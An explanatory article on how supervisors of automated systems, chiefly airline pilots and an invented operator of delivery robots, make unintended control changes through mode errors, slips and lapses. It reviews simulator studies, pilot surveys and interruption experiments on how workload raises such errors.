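# How supervisors of automated systems change controls by mistake under high workload, and which designs prevent it

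## What is an unintended control change?

An unintended control change is a change in the state of an automated system that its supervisor causes without meaning to, either by doing something or by leaving something undone. For example, a pilot might dial in a lower altitude without meaning to make the engines drop to idle, or a technician might silence a gas detector for a test and forget to switch it back on before going home. Human factors specialists, who study how people and equipment work together, have drawn many of their cases from aircraft cockpits, but *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* reports the same patterns among physicians who use computer-based systems in critical care.

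Supervisors of automated systems spend most of the working day setting goals for the system, watching it, and stepping in when needed, rather than steering or regulating anything by hand. This work is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes systems, such as power plants and modern aircraft, in which a computer closes the control loop by reading the sensors and continually correcting the rudder or valve, while a person supplies the starting conditions and an occasional adjustment. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Unintended changes can most obviously occur during programming and intervening, when the supervisor gives the system commands, but a supervisor who monitors badly can also leave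 a wrong setting in place.

In an invented example, a woman in an office supervises six robots that deliver parcels along a town's pavements. The robots steer themselves. Her screen has a panel for each robot, with a camera picture and three buttons. "Hold" stops the robot. "Release" starts it moving again under its own control. "Manual" lets her drive it with a joystick. A switch at the top of the screen sets whether "hold" and "release" act on one robot or all six.

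Both the switch and the "manual" button change the mode. A mode is a setting that determines what an input does and what the automation will do next. Modes make a machine flexible, but they also make mode errors possible. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) traces the name to early text editors. One experimental editor had a mode for writing text and another for giving commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the normal means of undoing the damage.

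Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that a mode error occurs only when the same action has different effects in different modes and the user has lost track of the mode or confused what each mode requires. An old text editor changed mode only when its user acted, but cockpit automation can also change mode by itself. The pilot therefore needs what they call mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

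This takes effort, which is limited. Workload is the demand that current tasks make on a person's attention, memory and time. Automation lowers the workload for each machine but may still raise the total. According to *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014), a person can manage fewer drones by flying them manually than by supervising them, because manual control takes much more attention. The robot supervisor who presses "manual" for one robot therefore has little attention left for the other five. However, *Automation*, part of a 2003 design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that supervisors may carry a higher mental workload than manual controllers, because monitoring, diagnosis and planning are themselves demanding.

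Supervisors often discover an unintended change through an automation surprise, when the automation does something they did not expect or fails to do what they expected. De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and found an average of three surprises per pilot per year, rarely with serious consequences. That figure is hard to convert into a rate of unintended changes, because some surprises have nothing to do with the pilot's own inputs and some unintended changes go unnoticed. Even a harmless surprise creates additional workload, as Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* notes.

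### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists commonly sort errors by where they depart from the intention. Norman defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but rests on a wrong belief. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason makes much the same division by asking whether the person intended to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved their goal. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If they went as planned but missed the goal, it is probably a mistake. For example, a physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, while one who calculates the dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

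Norman also explains how slips happen. An intention such as "drive home" activates a set of smaller action programs, which he calls schemas. Each schema runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions, and the more active it is, the less exact the match needs to be. This lets skilled people carry out a routine without thinking about each movement, but it also causes slips. A driver who meant to stop at the fish shop may drive straight home because the schema for the usual route is more active than the schema for the detour. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to habits that take over in this way.

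Whether an error is a slip or a mistake affects what a person can notice. Norman argues that to detect an error, people must compare what they expected with what occurred, and must do so at the right level. He describes a van driver who wanted the passenger to adjust the mirror but asked for the "window" instead, and kept repeating the request as the passenger grew more confused. Norman thinks the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, but not whether it was the right word. Mistakes pose a more general difficulty because the action matches the intention, so comparing the two reveals no error. People discover a mistake only afterwards, from its consequences, according to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020). *Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, distinguishes three ways people discover errors: from the action itself,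 from its outcome, or because something stops them from going on.

Mode errors are hard to classify in this scheme. Norman calls them slips, but he also says that the intention and the execution are both correct and that the person has misread the situation. By the definitions above, that makes a mode error a mistake, and Reason's questions lead to the same answer. A person who makes a mode error will find nothing wrong with her own movements, however closely she watches them.

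### Five routes to an unintended change

The supervisor of the six robots can cause a change she did not mean to cause in five ways:

1. She operates the wrong control.
2. She operates the right control in the wrong mode.
3. She gives an input to one function that also switches off another.
4. She switches something off on purpose and forgets to restore it.
5. She gives the automation a wrong answer or approval.

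Collections of errors do not show how common each of these is. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He gave no percentages for his own observations because observers record errors selectively.

The simplest unintended control change is pressing the wrong control. Suppose robot 3 is heading for an open cellar hatch, and the supervisor reaches for its "hold" button but presses the one for robot 4, in the next panel. Norman would call this a description error, a slip in which a person's intention is too imprecise to distinguish the target from something similar. In one slip he collected, a person meant to switch off a camera's exposure meter but pressed the shutter. The robot supervisor will usually notice the mistake at once, because robot 4 stops while robot 3 keeps moving. But if robot 4 was already waiting at a kerb, its picture does not change. The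 only sign is then that robot 3 keeps moving, which for a second or two looks like an ordinary connection delay.

Suppose robots 2 and 5 are both on hold, robot 2 because a customer is out and robot 5 because workmen have opened a trench in front of it. During the supervisor's break, a colleague turns the switch to "all" and leaves it there. When she comes back, she presses "release" for robot 2, and robot 5 also sets off, towards the trench. She probably does not notice at once, because she pressed the button she meant to press and robot 2 moved off as it should. The switch position and robot 5's panel would show her the error, but she has no reason to look at either. Sarter and Woods list shared use of a system among the things that make its state hard to track.

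People also lose track of the state of machines that have no computers. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," he told the inquest. Reason, who reports the case, classes it as a habit that took over. It also has the form of a mode error, because the driver's action would have suited the single-decker he had in mind.

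A supervisor who knows which mode is active can still change a control by mistake if her input has a side effect. Suppose boxes block the path of robot 4, and she presses "manual" to steer around them. On these robots, "manual" also turns off the automatic stop for obstacles, because the designers assumed that whoever steers will also brake. She does not know this or has forgotten it. The automatic stop is a critical function, one whose loss can lead to serious harm before anyone restores it. The robot steers as she expects, so unless the screen shows that the automatic stop is off, she finds out only when a child steps onto the pavement and the robot does not stop.

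Sarter and Woods describe an airliner crash at Bangalore in which an input had this double effect. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously entered, and on their reading he did not realise it was that close. Because it was, the new selection also activated a descent mode that idled the engines and ignored the altitude limits the crew had programmed. The crew did not discover this until 10 seconds before impact. The case overlaps with mode error, as real cases tend to, because the pilot was also wrong about which phase the system was in.

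A supervisor can also make an unintended control change without pressing a wrong button, by forgetting to restore a setting. Suppose she puts robot 6 on hold beside the ambulance entrance of a clinic so that a class of schoolchildren can pass. She means to release it in a minute, but a customer telephones about robot 2 and she leaves robot 6 on hold for an hour. The change is unintended because she didn't mean the hold to last that long. This is a lapse in Reason's sense, a failure to remember something one means to do later, and he considers this kind of memory particularly prone to failure. He also holds that omissions are the most frequent type of error, because a person can miss a necessary step when planning a sequence, storing it in memory, carrying it out or checking on progress. The supervisor has almost no chance of noticing the lapse at once, because robot 6 is where she put it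 and nothing looks wrong until an ambulance arrives. Norman observes that when a person forgets both the intention and the action, there is little to signal the error, even to an onlooker.

Finally, robot 1 halts at a kerb and the screen shows the question "Is the road clear?", with "release" for yes and "hold" for no. The supervisor sees an empty road and presses "release", but a parked lorry hides a motorcycle. She will not notice her mistake by herself until the motorcycle comes into view. She can find out sooner only if something blocks the release, such as a sensor on the robot that detects the motorcycle.

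This is a borderline case because she intended the answer. In a mode error, the command has an effect the person did not expect, but here the command does what she expected and she is wrong only about the road. There is still good reason to count it as an unintended control change, because the robot would have stayed at the kerb without her approval and she did not mean to send it into traffic.

### What the subject leaves out

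Unintended control changes don't include deliberate disabling. The FAA notes that people tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off an alarm that is seldom genuine. A supervisor who turns such an alarm off for good has made a deliberate change, but if she meant to turn it off for only ten minutes and forgot to turn it back on, the change counts as unintended. The button press can be the same in both cases, so the classification depends on her intention, which an investigator may find hard to establish afterwards.

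The definition also excludes purely technical failures, such as a burned-out obstacle sensor on robot 4, because the supervisor has changed nothing. Mode changes that the automation makes on its own are harder to classify. For instance, a flight computer may change modes when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew programmed much earlier. The change itself may be what the designers intended rather than a pilot error. But if the pilot misses it and then gives an input that suits the old mode, that input is a mode error and counts as an unintended control change.

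### Accidental operation and speed in an emergency

A cover, a second press, or a block that lifts only under stated conditions can prevent unintended changes by making a control harder to operate. These safeguards can also delay an operator who needs the control to work immediately. For example, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second moves three metres in the two seconds it takes to read and answer "Are you sure?".

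Pilots can be slow to switch automation off even without such obstacles. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a simulated mission in which air traffic control told them, during the approach, to leave the automatic approach mode and change course to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to disengage the mode. Fourteen also mistook at least one inappropriate method for a correct one, which could have delayed their response. A latch or question would have added to any delay.

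The FAA standard contains the same conflict. Automation should allow manual override and let users switch easily between modes, but it should also prevent the use of potentially unsafe modes or alert the user that a mode may be hazardous. Each requirement is sensible, but a mode that is generally unsafe can be necessary in a particular situation.

For the robots, considering each command separately removes part of the conflict. An accidental "hold" usually does no more than delay a parcel, so "hold" can remain a single press. An accidental "release" can put a robot in a trench, and supervisors rarely need to release a robot in a hurry, so requiring a second press seems reasonable. "Manual" is more difficult because the supervisor needs it fastest when a robot is steering itself into trouble, but it also turns off the obstacle stop.

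## Why do trained supervisors lose track of the mode?

Airline pilots train on their aircraft type and use its automation almost every working day, yet they too lose track of the mode. Sarter and Woods attribute much of this to how cockpit automation has grown. Early systems had few modes and showed the current one in a single place. They also responded quickly, so operators tended to notice their errors in time. The airliners that Sarter and Woods studied in the early 1990s had at least five ways to change altitude alone. Pilots had to know how the aircraft would behave in each mode and how to switch between modes. They also had to work out which mode was active from indications scattered over several displays.

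### How modes change unnoticed

Some controls do different things in different modes. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) describes a knob on the Airbus A320 that sets the angle of descent in flight path angle mode and the feet lost per minute in vertical speed mode. A push-button switches between the two modes. The original panel showed both values as two digits with a minus sign, so "-32" meant 3.2 degrees in one mode and 3,200 feet per minute in the other. A pilot who dialed the right number in the wrong mode would therefore see the digits he expected. In the study's simulator, 3,200 feet per minute came to about eight degrees, far steeper than the intended approach. A later modification gave vertical speed four digits, which makes the two values easier to tell apart, but the knob still has two functions.

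Modes can also change when nobody touches the controls. *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) sorts mode changes by their trigger. A commanded change happens as soon as the pilot selects a mode. An uncommanded change happens without direct input from the pilot, often to keep the aircraft within its limits, for example when it is flying too fast. In a conditional change, the pilot arms a mode that takes over once the aircraft meets some condition, such as crossing the radio beam that leads down to the runway, and the pilot may have done several other things by then.

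In vertical navigation (VNAV), an uncommanded change can be hard to recognize. A computer calculates a descent path in advance, using the forecast wind. If the tailwind is stronger than forecast, the aircraft speeds up to stay on the path and is allowed to drift up to 150 feet above it. If the aircraft cannot stay within that margin without speeding up further, the automation stops following the path and holds a speed instead. Albano and colleagues, drawing on work by Duan and Haag, point out that the programming screen shows only the words "drag required". A pilot has to infer from this that the aircraft may no longer meet the altitude limits on its route.

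An input intended for something else can also activate a mode. Sarter and Woods describe three ways pilots could enter the descent mode that idled the engines at Bangalore: pulling the altitude knob after selecting a lower altitude, pulling the speed knob while "expedite" mode was active, or just selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was closing in on its previous target. The third is what happened at Bangalore. A pilot who expects no mode change has little reason to watch for one, and Sarter and Woods think this is why the crew missed the indication.

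In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe presented airline pilots with a related case. An aircraft is climbing to a newly assigned altitude. Just as the automation prepares to level off, air traffic control assigns an altitude below the aircraft's present one. The pilot sets the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off. The table shows each step, using invented altitudes.

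| Event | What the automation does | What the pilot is likely to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot sets 10,000 feet | Climbs towards 10,000 feet | Level flight at 10,000 feet |
| The aircraft passes 9,500 feet | Enters altitude capture and flashes "ACQ" | Level flight at 10,000 feet |
| The pilot sets 9,000 feet | Does not act on the new setting | A descent to 9,000 feet |
| The aircraft passes 10,000 feet | Keeps climbing | A descent to 9,000 feet |

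The mode changes in the second row without any input from the pilot, but nothing looks wrong until later. Mauro and colleagues explain that the automation does not respond to further inputs once it is in altitude capture. This explains why the command had no effect, but not why the aircraft failed to level off at 10,000 feet. Presumably the new setting replaced the old one, so the only remaining target was below the aircraft, which was still climbing.

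The altitude at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and height, and the crew cannot set it, which makes this harder for pilots to learn. Knowledge of one aircraft also does not carry over safely to another. At Bangalore, selecting a lower altitude in the corresponding phase produced a descent with idle engines, whereas on this aircraft it produces no descent.

### Searching a design for hidden mode changes

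Designers can write a table like this for a whole autopilot and have a program work through the possible sequences of events. Rushby, Crow and Palmer modelled both the autopilot and the pilot's understanding of it, and looked for points where the two differed. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) reports that this approach could predict a particular conflict between a crew and the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner. But someone must first guess how pilots misunderstand the autopilot, and if the guess is wrong, the program can miss a conflict that real pilots will meet.

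Pizziol and colleagues avoid this guess by assuming that the pilot understands the autopilot perfectly and can go wrong only by missing a change. They use a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. Each place stands for a state, such as "climb" or "level off". One token marks the autopilot's actual state, and another marks the state the pilot believes it is in. Both tokens move when the pilot presses a button, but only the autopilot's token moves when the autopilot changes state and the pilot misses it. Any later step that needs both tokens in the same state is then blocked, and Pizziol and colleagues look for these blocked steps.

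They tried the method on an autopilot they had designed themselves, with features borrowed from real ones. It found three mode changes that led to a blocked step:

- **An unwanted climb.** The aircraft is levelling off and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed. The autopilot climbs at 1,000 feet per minute to slow it down, and the main display shows the new vertical speed in red.
- **A masked disconnection.** A strong tailwind pushes the aircraft past its maximum speed and the autopilot disconnects. An overspeed alarm sounds, but it suppresses the disconnection alarm because the system cannot play both at once.
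- **An unwanted level-off.** The aircraft is descending close to its maximum speed. The speed protection calls for a climb, which contradicts the lower altitude the pilot has selected, so the autopilot levels off instead.

Learning this before anyone flies the aircraft costs far less than discovering it in service. But Pizziol and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the method finds every conflict. They also say it produces no false positives, because it reports only situations that may remain unresolved. That is true but not very informative, since "may" covers both changes that nearly every pilot would miss and changes that nearly every pilot would catch. The Petri net does not distinguish among the three conflicts, so the team had to test pilots in a simulator to find out how they differed.

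### What pilots notice in a simulator

Ten general aviation pilots with 55 to 12,000 flight hours flew with the new autopilot. The conditions favoured the pilots. The experimenters warned them that abnormal situations would come up and taught them the autopilot's logic until they could recall it at least twice. In an hour of simulator training, the pilots also practised with the automatic behaviours that would later cause the conflicts. The test flight lasted only 15 minutes.

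| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Pilots who noticed | Pilots who resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The unwanted climb came shortly after take-off, when air traffic control had told the pilots to level off because another aircraft was approaching above them. Eight of the nine pilots who faced it flew too high. In the debriefing, all eight said they hadn't noticed the mode change or the excess altitude, although the experimenters judged that one of them had reacted at the time. The pilots said they had been busy entering instructions from air traffic control.

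The disconnection happened in a quieter phase, close to the target altitude, when the pilots were already watching the altimeter. They all saw that something was wrong. They only had to press the autopilot button to correct it, but half of them took more than 18 seconds to do so.

Nearly all the pilots noticed the unwanted level-off, but only one said he had understood it. The rest thought the autopilot had broken down.

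Pizziol and colleagues presented the conflicts in the same order to everyone, so the results do not separate the effect of each conflict from the effects of workload or practice. They also note that light-aircraft pilots have less experience with automation than airline pilots. The main result is still striking, because few airline pilots are likely to have practised a particular mode change in the previous hour or so.

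Airline pilots did no better in the experiment by Johnson and Pritchett. Twelve pilots, with an average of 9,800 flight hours, flew approaches in a simulator using flight path angle mode. The experimenters deliberately misled them by saying the study was about when they would take manual control after seeing the runway. This kept their attention on the view ahead and on the head-up display, a glass screen in front of the window that shows flight information. During the fourth approach, an experimenter acting as co-pilot switched to vertical speed mode, and the aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet per minute.

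Only one of the twelve pilots recognised the wrong mode, and he did so at once. Another took manual control after the aircraft had lost about 1,500 feet. Six took over after losing about 2,800 feet, when they were roughly 500 feet above the ground and too low to avoid hitting it. The other four did nothing before impact.

These pilots were paying attention. All of them commented on the high rate of descent, and most also mentioned the rising speed. Some asked for speed brakes or for a slightly shallower flight path angle, although flight path angle mode was no longer active. One attributed the descent to that mode. Only two noticed the labels that show the active mode, both after they had taken over. The pilots apparently judged the automation by what the aircraft was doing, then tried to fit this to the mode they believed was active.

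The experiment probably overstates how often a real crew would fail. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the simulator had no ground proximity warning. Johnson and Pritchett also expect two pilots to recognise the problem faster than one. The pilots had not made the wrong selection themselves, so they could not catch it by remembering what they had done. The situation was still realistic, because crews had selected vertical speed instead of a three-degree descent on approaches to Gatwick in 1988 and San Diego in 1990. Both crews recovered only after descending too low.

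In the simulated flight where pilots had to break off an automatic approach, Sarter and Woods also tested the pilots' wider knowledge of the aircraft, a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen of the twenty pilots had experience with it, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and answered questions along the way. Fewer than six had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, and most of the difficulties arose in less common situations.

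One of these was an abandoned take-off at about 40 knots. The autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically, pushes the thrust levers to take-off power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. Above that speed the pilot can move them by hand. A pilot who abandons the take-off below 64 knots has to switch off the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back, or it will push them forward again. Thirteen of the twenty pilots did not realize that the autothrottle was controlling the power. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said that he was just following standard procedure. Some who got it wrong could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, because the pilots had it but did not use it when they needed it.

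About half the pilots did not understand what would happen if the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides its final descent. Only five knew when to expect the indication that go-around mode, which is used to break off a landing, was available. Several entered a new target but did not activate a mode to reach it, then wondered why the aircraft did not respond. A human co-pilot would have understood that a pilot who set a new heading wanted to fly it.

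The scenario concentrated on situations where earlier work had found problems, so these proportions are not error rates for ordinary flights. But the experimenters told the pilots not to hurry and asked their knowledge questions when the workload was low, so the same gaps would presumably matter more in normal operations.

### How often pilots report it

Surveys give a better idea of frequency. The Dutch airline pilots reported an average of three automation surprises a year and flew a median of 28 flights a month, which is very roughly one surprise per hundred flights. According to de Boer and Hurts, fewer than 10 per cent of the surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, and each pilot could expect an event serious enough to report once every one to three years.

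Albano and colleagues asked pilots in Brazil similar questions, but specifically about mode confusion. Their 145 respondents, most of whom flew the Boeing 737, reported an average of two cases in the previous year. A third reported none. One respondent reported more than twenty but also said that such cases were rare. When asked which phase of flight was most prone to mode confusion, 81 per cent named the approach, the descent or a go-around, and nobody named cruise. The modes that most often confused them were all variants of VNAV.

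Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, found much the same concentration in reports from US airline crews to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a national collection of incident reports. They identified 234 surprises in 558 reports from 2012 that mentioned automation. Of these surprises, 55 per cent occurred during arrival or approach. In 64 per cent, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. An unexpected mode change was itself the surprise in only 10 cases. This agrees well with Johnson and Pritchett's simulator results. Pilots tend to discover a mode problem from the movement of the aircraft rather than from the mode display.

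Trippe and Mauro could identify a triggering event in 213 cases from the incident reports, and attributed 66 per cent of them to something the pilots had done. More than half of those pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, and another fifth were dealing with an equipment problem. A typical pilot in these reports changes the programmed route at a controller's request, makes an error, and is surprised some time later when the aircraft turns the wrong way.

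These sources differ on who notices the surprise. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) reports that 89 per cent of pilots in the Dutch survey said they had noticed it themselves, and none said that air traffic control had. In the US reports, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 20 per cent of cases, and they noticed first in 63 per cent of course deviations. Selection may explain part of the difference, since crews have more reason to file a report when a controller has seen the aircraft off course. Pilots may also be more likely to remember surprises they caught themselves, though De Boer and Dekker consider this far-fetched.

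Self-reports also leave out whatever pilots never noticed. Eight pilots in the French simulator climbed towards another aircraft and said afterwards that they had seen nothing unusual, so they would have reported no automation surprises on that flight. No one knows how many such cases the surveys miss.

Pilots' accounts of what caused a surprise are also unreliable. In the Dutch survey, 63 per cent named a system malfunction as a cause of their latest surprise. De Boer and Dekker think most of these pilots had misunderstood a system that was working properly, because aircraft systems are very reliable. The unwanted level-off in the simulator supports this interpretation, since nearly every pilot thought the autopilot had failed when it was working as designed. But equipment does sometimes fail, so it would be a mistake to treat all of the 63 per cent as misunderstanding. Trippe and Mauro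 attributed 24 per cent of their cases to the automation or another technical system, though the reports rarely contained enough information to verify a fault.

### Poor displays, wrong beliefs or too little monitoring

Researchers disagree about which of these explanations matters most. Sarter and Woods blame both gaps in pilots' knowledge of the automation and displays that show too little about it. Others put more weight on complacency, the tendency to trust automation too much and check it too little.

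Johnson and Pritchett's pilots found the mode labels easy to miss, because the labels were outside their line of sight and looked much alike. Half of them wanted more distinctive labels. But poor labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the vertical speed was on the head-up display in front of the pilots. They read it correctly and found it alarming, but still did not work out what had happened. Some held back because they thought the steep descent might be necessary to maintain the angle they had asked for.

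Mauro and colleagues tested the explanation from wrong beliefs more directly, because their pilots had nothing to monitor. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of surprising events and asked what could have caused them. Of 202 questionnaires, 178 were usable. The proportion of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations depended heavily on the event:

- 83 per cent could explain why an aircraft had overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn.
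- 49 per cent could explain the altitude capture case.
- 48 per cent could explain why an aircraft had not turned immediately after take-off, when the pilot had selected a new heading.
- 29 per cent could explain why an aircraft had not joined the approach to a new runway.
- 21 per cent could explain why an aircraft in VNAV had missed its altitude restrictions.

Mauro and colleagues think the overshoot was easy to explain because a pilot who flies by hand can make the same error for the same reason. Hand flying has no equivalent of altitude capture, so the pilot has to remember the rule. The last two cases also depend on calculations inside the flight computer that the pilot cannot see. The instructions acknowledged that the events might not apply to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time, so some wrong answers may reflect unfamiliar equipment. Even so, the pilots knew something surprising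 had happened and could offer as many explanations as they liked. More careful monitoring would not have helped the half who could not explain altitude capture.

The argument that pilots monitor the mode too little rests partly on where they look. Albano and colleagues cite research by Mumaw and colleagues in which crews spent less than 5 per cent of their viewing time on the mode annunciator, the strip at the top of the main flight display. Polson and Javaux, whom Albano and colleagues also cite, conclude that most monitoring errors are not deliberate breaches of company rules. Pilots have other evidence of the mode. When they select one, they also see the thrust and flight indications change, and after years of flying they recognise the pattern. Relying on this pattern works well when the pilot has just commanded the mode change, but much less well when nobody commanded it, because the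 pilot is not expecting a pattern.

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to test the complacency explanation against an alternative. Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model emphasises excessive trust and biased attention. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's model, pilots keep trying to fit what they see into their current understanding. De Boer and Dekker took the complacency model to predict that a surprise will sharply reduce trust, that pilots will usually discover it through an alarm or a colleague, and that they will blame excessive trust. The responses did not seem to fit any of these predictions. Trust did not change in 59 per cent of cases, most pilots said they had made the discovery themselves, and they named lack of knowledge more often than complacency.

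This evidence is weaker than it looks. The discovery figure leaves out undiscovered cases, where complacency would do the most harm. The comparison of causes also depends on what the percentages are shares of. De Boer and Dekker's 12 per cent for excessive trust is 38 mentions out of the 315 reasons that pilots gave. As a share of the 180 surprises, it is 21 per cent. If their 19 per cent for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems is a share of surprises, as their figure for malfunctions is, then pilots blamed the two about equally often. People may also be slow to recognise complacency in themselves.

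The simulator results are hard to explain by a lack of knowledge or a lack of attention alone. Pizziol's pilots had just learned the autopilot's logic and could recite it, yet most missed the unwanted climb while they were busy. Most did notice the unwanted level-off but could not make sense of it. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots cannot watch every indication all the time, and on a long flight do not need to, but they must predict when a mode is likely to change and look at the right display at that moment. A pilot who misunderstands the automation will look at the wrong time. Better monitoring therefore depends partly on better knowledge and partly on having attention to spare.

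The evidence is mixed on whether experience supplies that knowledge. Mauro and colleagues found no relation between the quality of pilots' explanations and their flight hours, years of flying, experience with automation or source of training. Johnson and Pritchett found no difference by flight hours either, but with only twelve pilots they could have detected only a large one. In the surveys, however, less experienced pilots reported more trouble. De Boer and Hurts found this among Dutch pilots, and in Brazil 53 per cent of pilots with more than 12,000 hours reported no mode confusion in the previous year, compared with 12 per cent of those with fewer than 4,000.

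Both findings can be true, because an experienced pilot may learn which modes cause trouble and avoid them without learning how they work. Sarter and Woods similarly observed that when a situation became too complicated or time was short, pilots could abandon the programmed route and use simpler modes that respond only to direct commands. Pilots with more experience of the automation were also better at choosing a mode to suit the circumstances. Senior pilots may also notice fewer of their own confusions or be less willing to report them, and the surveys cannot rule this out.

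Experience does not reliably fill the gaps in a pilot's knowledge of the automation. Most flying is routine, and the automation works well in routine situations. The situations that would expose a wrong belief are rare, and pilots may not know that they hold one. A captain can fly for years without learning what the autothrottle does below 64 knots if he has never had to abandon a take-off at that speed.

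## How does high workload raise the chance of a wrong action?

The pilots in Pizziol's study were entering instructions from air traffic control when they missed the unwanted climb. Experiments have identified several distinct errors that busy people make. They may lose their place in a procedure after an interruption, leave out the last step of a task, fail to hear an alarm, or forget something they put off. These errors have different causes, and workload increases some more than others.

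### Losing one's place after an interruption

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. They had 300 students repeat seven steps in the order of the letters in "UNRAVEL". Each step was a simple choice about the characters on the screen. For U, the student decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, and for R, whether a character was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step was due. Each step had its own two keys, so a key press showed which step the student thought was due. About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters in it before going on.

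Interruptions in which students typed four characters lasted 4.4 seconds on average. Students did the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time immediately afterwards, compared with 1.8 per cent on later steps. When they typed two characters, the interruption averaged 2.8 seconds and the rates were 4.3 and 2.0 per cent. An ordinary step also took about 2.8 seconds, so time alone cannot explain why students lost their place. Altmann and colleagues think that attention to one step helps to activate the next, and that even a brief change of focus disrupts this process.

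When students chose the right step after an interruption, they answered it as accurately as before. They also hardly slowed down, taking 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the longer interruptions and no measurable extra time after the shorter ones. Someone who resumes in the wrong place may therefore carry out the wrong step almost as quickly and accurately as usual.

After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one. Repeating a step is often harmless, but if the step is pressing a button that switches between two modes, like the one on the A320 panel, the second press undoes the first.

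The experiment probably shows a larger effect than many workplaces would, because the students could rely only on memory. Altmann and colleagues point out that interruptions in earlier studies usually made people slower but no less accurate. Many of those studies used richer displays, which may have let people work out where they had stopped. Altmann and colleagues also note that people make few errors in routine tasks. When Botvinick and Bylsma studied interruptions in coffee-making, participants had to make 50 cups to produce enough errors to analyse.

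### Leaving out the last step

People often forget a step that remains after they achieve their main goal, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes a 1997 study of this by Byrne and Bovair, which used a computer game. Players had to switch on a tracker before firing at an enemy ship and switch it off after destroying the ship. Some also had to remember letters while they played.

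Players with a high memory capacity and no letters to remember forgot to switch off the tracker about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for players with a low capacity who also had to remember letters. This difference overstates the effect of workload, because the two groups also differed in capacity. Byrne and Bovair propose that destroying the ship completes the main goal, so players whose memory is overloaded easily forget the remaining step. A technician who silences a gas detector for a test could similarly forget to turn the alarm back on once she has the result.

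Li and colleagues tested interruptions in a simulated doughnut factory. Students entered settings in five compartments of a machine in a fixed order, and had to activate each compartment with a selector before using it. They then started the machine, read a report and pressed a button to clean the machine. By then a signal was already on, indicating that they should go to another computer to collect the next order. In some trials the experimenters interrupted them with 75 seconds of mental arithmetic. The table gives the error rates of the 31 students whose data the experimenters analysed.

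| Error | Directly after an interruption | Later, after an interruption | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not clean the machine | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Went to the wrong compartment | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Did not activate the compartment | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

An interruption just before the cleaning step more than tripled how often students omitted it, while an earlier interruption made almost no difference. This fits the idea that each step prompts the next. After an earlier interruption, students still had to read the report, which could remind them to clean.

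The third row is the most relevant to mode errors. Li and colleagues compare failing to activate a compartment with failing to select the right mode on a video recorder. Interruptions did not make activation failures more frequent. They suggest that this is because activation is an extra requirement of the machine that people have to recall deliberately, rather than part of the sequence of steps that an interruption disrupts. But students made only three such errors directly after an interruption, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The machine also stayed in the same state while students did the arithmetic, whereas in a cockpit or control room, a colleague or the automation may change the mode during an interruption.

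Students also made this error without being interrupted. They failed to activate a compartment 172 times in all and failed to clean the machine 56 times. High workload may therefore explain many omitted and misplaced steps but not most mode errors.

In a second experiment, students had to clean the machine after only a third of the orders. They omitted 27 per cent of the required cleanings, compared with 16 per cent in the first experiment. Li and colleagues made the step less frequent to weaken the habit, but they also made the task harder, because students had to remember until the end of the order whether a message at the start had told them to clean.

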